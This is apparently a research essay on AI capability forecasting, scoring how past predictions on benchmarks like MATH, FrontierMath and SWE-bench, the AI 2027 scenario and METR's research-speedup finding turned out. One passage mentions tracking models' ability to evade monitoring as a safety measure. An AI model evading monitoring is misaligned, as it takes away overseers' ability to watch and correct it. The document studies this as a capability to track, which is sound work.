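Pachocki conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, but he argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later techniques mostly draw them out. If so, a limit on how far loss can fall would also limit what reinforcement learning could eventually achieve. That second limit might be very high, since nobody has shown that even o3 used up what its pretraining made possible. Pretraining still matters. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

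Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. This combination would be harder to cheat than a single number. But a capability index depends on benchmarks, which saturate, so Kaplan's alternative has a problem that perplexity avoids.

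Both proposals suggest that people at two leading companies do not expect progress to stop by itself soon. Their expectation deserves some weight because they have access to unreleased models and internal forecasts. But their companies also have a commercial interest in the matter. Infobae points out that a company loses customers if it slows down alone, but not if its competitors slow down too, and companies that depend on investors have good reason to sound confident about future progress.

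### What "no clear ceiling" can mean

Nobody has found a level at which frontier models in general stop improving when developers give them more compute, better data or better training. If models had reached such a level, several companies would have released much more expensive models that scored no higher than their predecessors, even on tests that left plenty of room for improvement and after serious efforts to elicit the models' best performance. The public record contains nothing like this. GPT-4.5 disappointed people, but it did improve on GPT-4o.

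Progress may not continue indefinitely, or even at its present rate. Limits on chips and spending will probably slow the growth of compute within about five years, and nobody knows how much of the loss better algorithms could offset. Forecasters should therefore treat the period up to about 2030 differently from the period after it.

"No clear ceiling" is also too general for most practical purposes. In mathematics, the best human achievements are no longer an upper limit, and no other limit has replaced them. In work that only people can judge, models have not yet been shown to go far beyond human level, and there is a plausible reason they might not.

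## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to test the three views. If nobody can foresee new capabilities, even careful forecasters should often be badly wrong about them. If progress is regular, forecasters who extend past trends should do well. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasts of the technology should be more accurate than forecasts of its effects on society.

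Individual mistakes are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are overall, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Studies that score every question in a set are more reliable, though most cover only a year or two.

### Which abilities would arrive

In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the Harvard Business Review of what AI systems could and could not do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that the table includes none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025: answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics. Ng was describing the AI of the day, not making a forecast, but anyone who had assumed that future AI would be a better version of the systems in the table would have missed most of what came next.

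In an influential 2013 study of jobs at risk from automation, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks whose rules a programmer could write out in advance. Neural networks then learned many tasks whose rules nobody had written. Economists later described AI as a "prediction machine". That description fit the systems of the 2010s but not the chatbots and image generators that followed.

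Erdil concludes that trends are a good guide to how fast models will improve at tasks they can already do a little, but a bad guide to abilities they lack. To forecast those abilities, he would ask how much computing and data a human brain needs for the task, and how efficient evolution has made people at it. He therefore expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement. The mathematical results of 2026 and the models' continuing trouble with visual questions fit that forecast well, although models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he made it.

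Daniel Kokotajlo had some success with a more detailed forecast, the 2021 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor praised, which he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that the essay got the general course of the next few years right. But Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared when the article came out. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is a sympathetic judge because he later worked with Kokotajlo. Still, the essay is evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do, unless Kokotajlo just happened to be lucky among the many who tried.

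### Scores on the MATH benchmark

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022. On that day, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. If Google had waited until July, the forecasters would have slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

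In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) found that forecasters had predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual score was about 68%, which was also far outside what they had thought likely. Models improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting images altered to fool them.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made their errors look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed the score Google reached in 2022.

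The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well as he did, followed by AI experts and then by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because many had not heard that Google had just reached 50%.

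The same benchmark therefore went from nearly unpredictable to fairly predictable within a year, once models had some competence at it, which is the pattern Erdil describes. This suggests that knowing the latest results helps more here than a general talent for forecasting.

### FrontierMath and the expert panel

FrontierMath is a much harder set of math problems, which Epoch AI divides into tiers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) asked 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, what AI would score on it by 2030. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more on Tiers 1 to 3.

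Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on this question rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI had passed the experts' forecast for 2030 within ten months of the forecast's publication. Todd, who was on the panel and more optimistic than most of its members, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

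Forecasts for the hardest problems, in Tier 4, failed even faster. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). This miss proves little by itself, because events with a 4% chance should happen once in 25 times and only a few dozen people had traded, but it does show how little warning people had.

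Forecasters did no better on research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026. That November, the Lean and Mathlib communities verified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had expected such rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

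Nearly everyone on the panel knew that models would get better at mathematics, but they misjudged how quickly FrontierMath scores would improve. In his 7% forecast, Todd also expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

### Would a simple trend line have done better?

At the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, a forecaster could have extended the trend in several ways. The best score a year earlier was either 2% or 24%, depending on whether one counted o3, a model OpenAI announced that December. The forecaster could then draw a straight line, or an S-shaped curve on which the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each month. The four combinations give these predictions for September 2026:

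| Score taken for December 2024 | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, so all four extrapolations are too low. But even the slowest reaches 75% by early 2028, well before the experts expected it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who answered before they could see the score for the end of 2025. Extrapolation also takes judgment, as the wide range of results shows, because the forecaster has to choose a starting point and a curve.

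Todd blames his own errors on similar choices. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that on an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, proved too low within weeks. In late 2025, the median expert on the same panel predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but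 together had solved three different ones. A forecaster who counted every problem that any model had solved would have started from 20% and been less surprised.

### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

The best check on these stories comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

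| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
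| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, even though every score had changed a great deal. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is strong evidence that AI progress on existing tests can be predicted a year ahead.

Most of these forecasters worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this were no better than the rest at predicting the following year's scores.

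Forecasters did worse on questions about danger. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for their ability to act autonomously, and 30% for their ability to help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared gap between these forecasts and 100% is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

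These results fit fairly well with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that technology is easier to predict than its effects. The error on revenue is awkward for them, though, because customers paid nearly twice as much as forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence that her revenue forecast was also far too low, while her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high.

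In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks.

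Todd's comparison of several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 gives a similar result. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by then. He chose which forecasts to compare, so his ranking is weaker evidence than a survey with a fixed list of questions.

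The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, which cover the AI industry as well as the technology. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Nobody can tell whether this is a good record because the predictions have no probabilities attached, and a forecaster can get a larger share right by making safer predictions.

Forecasters also disagreed about when AI would match them at forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recalls that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The superforecasters' median date for AI beating them on the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July 2026, the institute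 announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Cowen was much closer than Silver, but AI has not clearly beaten the superforecasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it would do no better than trained people has held so far.

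### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Forecasts have also been too optimistic, most famously about driverless cars. In April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. By November 2026, according to Fortune, its competitor Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expects driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030.

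Musk's mistake fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why driverless cars took so long. Other forecasts that were too high, such as those for propaganda and public concern, also depended on how people would react. One exception is SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters overestimated scores on it even though it is a purely technical test of a skill that developers were working hard to improve.

Forecasts about the AI industry can also fail independently of forecasts about the models. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

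### *AI 2027* compared with events

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several others published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI companies automate coding early in 2027, use it to speed up their own research, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario includes enough figures for readers to compare it with actual events.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. An average that counted every prediction equally gave 75%. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

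By August, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revenue was even further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that it projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam, however, thinks the scenario greatly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can handle.

The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario, China's government is merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not visibly happened. One company also has a lead of three to nine months, whereas in early 2026 the leading American companies were at most about two months apart.

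One technical prediction in *AI 2027* was strikingly accurate. In the scenario, the leading model becomes skilled at hacking in late 2025 because its developer trained it to write code and browse the web. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill in almost the same terms in April 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had contributed more cautious estimates to the original, lists this and several other parallels but notes that a story is hard to score. A long scenario contains many details that could match real events, and readers tend to forget the ones that don't. Even so, the passage shows that someone foresaw the main ability of the model that surprised many people a year later.

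The writers' dates have moved much more than their general picture. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. FutureSearch reports that in April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster. People who study the question full time changed their estimates by years in response to a few months of results. They were right to respond to evidence, but an outsider should treat any single date from them as very uncertain.

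### How METR's finding surprised forecasters

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and only the pace was a surprise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in their group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

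Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt also had earlier warnings. In Redwood Research's article on software tasks, he wrote that two models from late 2025 were well above his expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again, even after he had allowed for the first surprise. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecaster's method is too slow, though a single error could be chance.

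However, METR's estimate does not settle a forecast the way a benchmark score does. If the true speedup were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share of the increase would amount to a speedup of 1.24 times, which is inside Greenblatt's range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report, as published after Anthropic's cuts, "is missing too much".

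Many forecasters revised their predictions considerably. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027, and his co-writers now also expect it in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to replace the human researchers will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

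These forecasts can be checked much sooner than most, but they may be hard to score. Lifland and colleagues assume that companies do not deliberately slow down, so if a long pause begins and the AI researcher they forecast does not exist by 2028, nobody will know whether their forecast was wrong.
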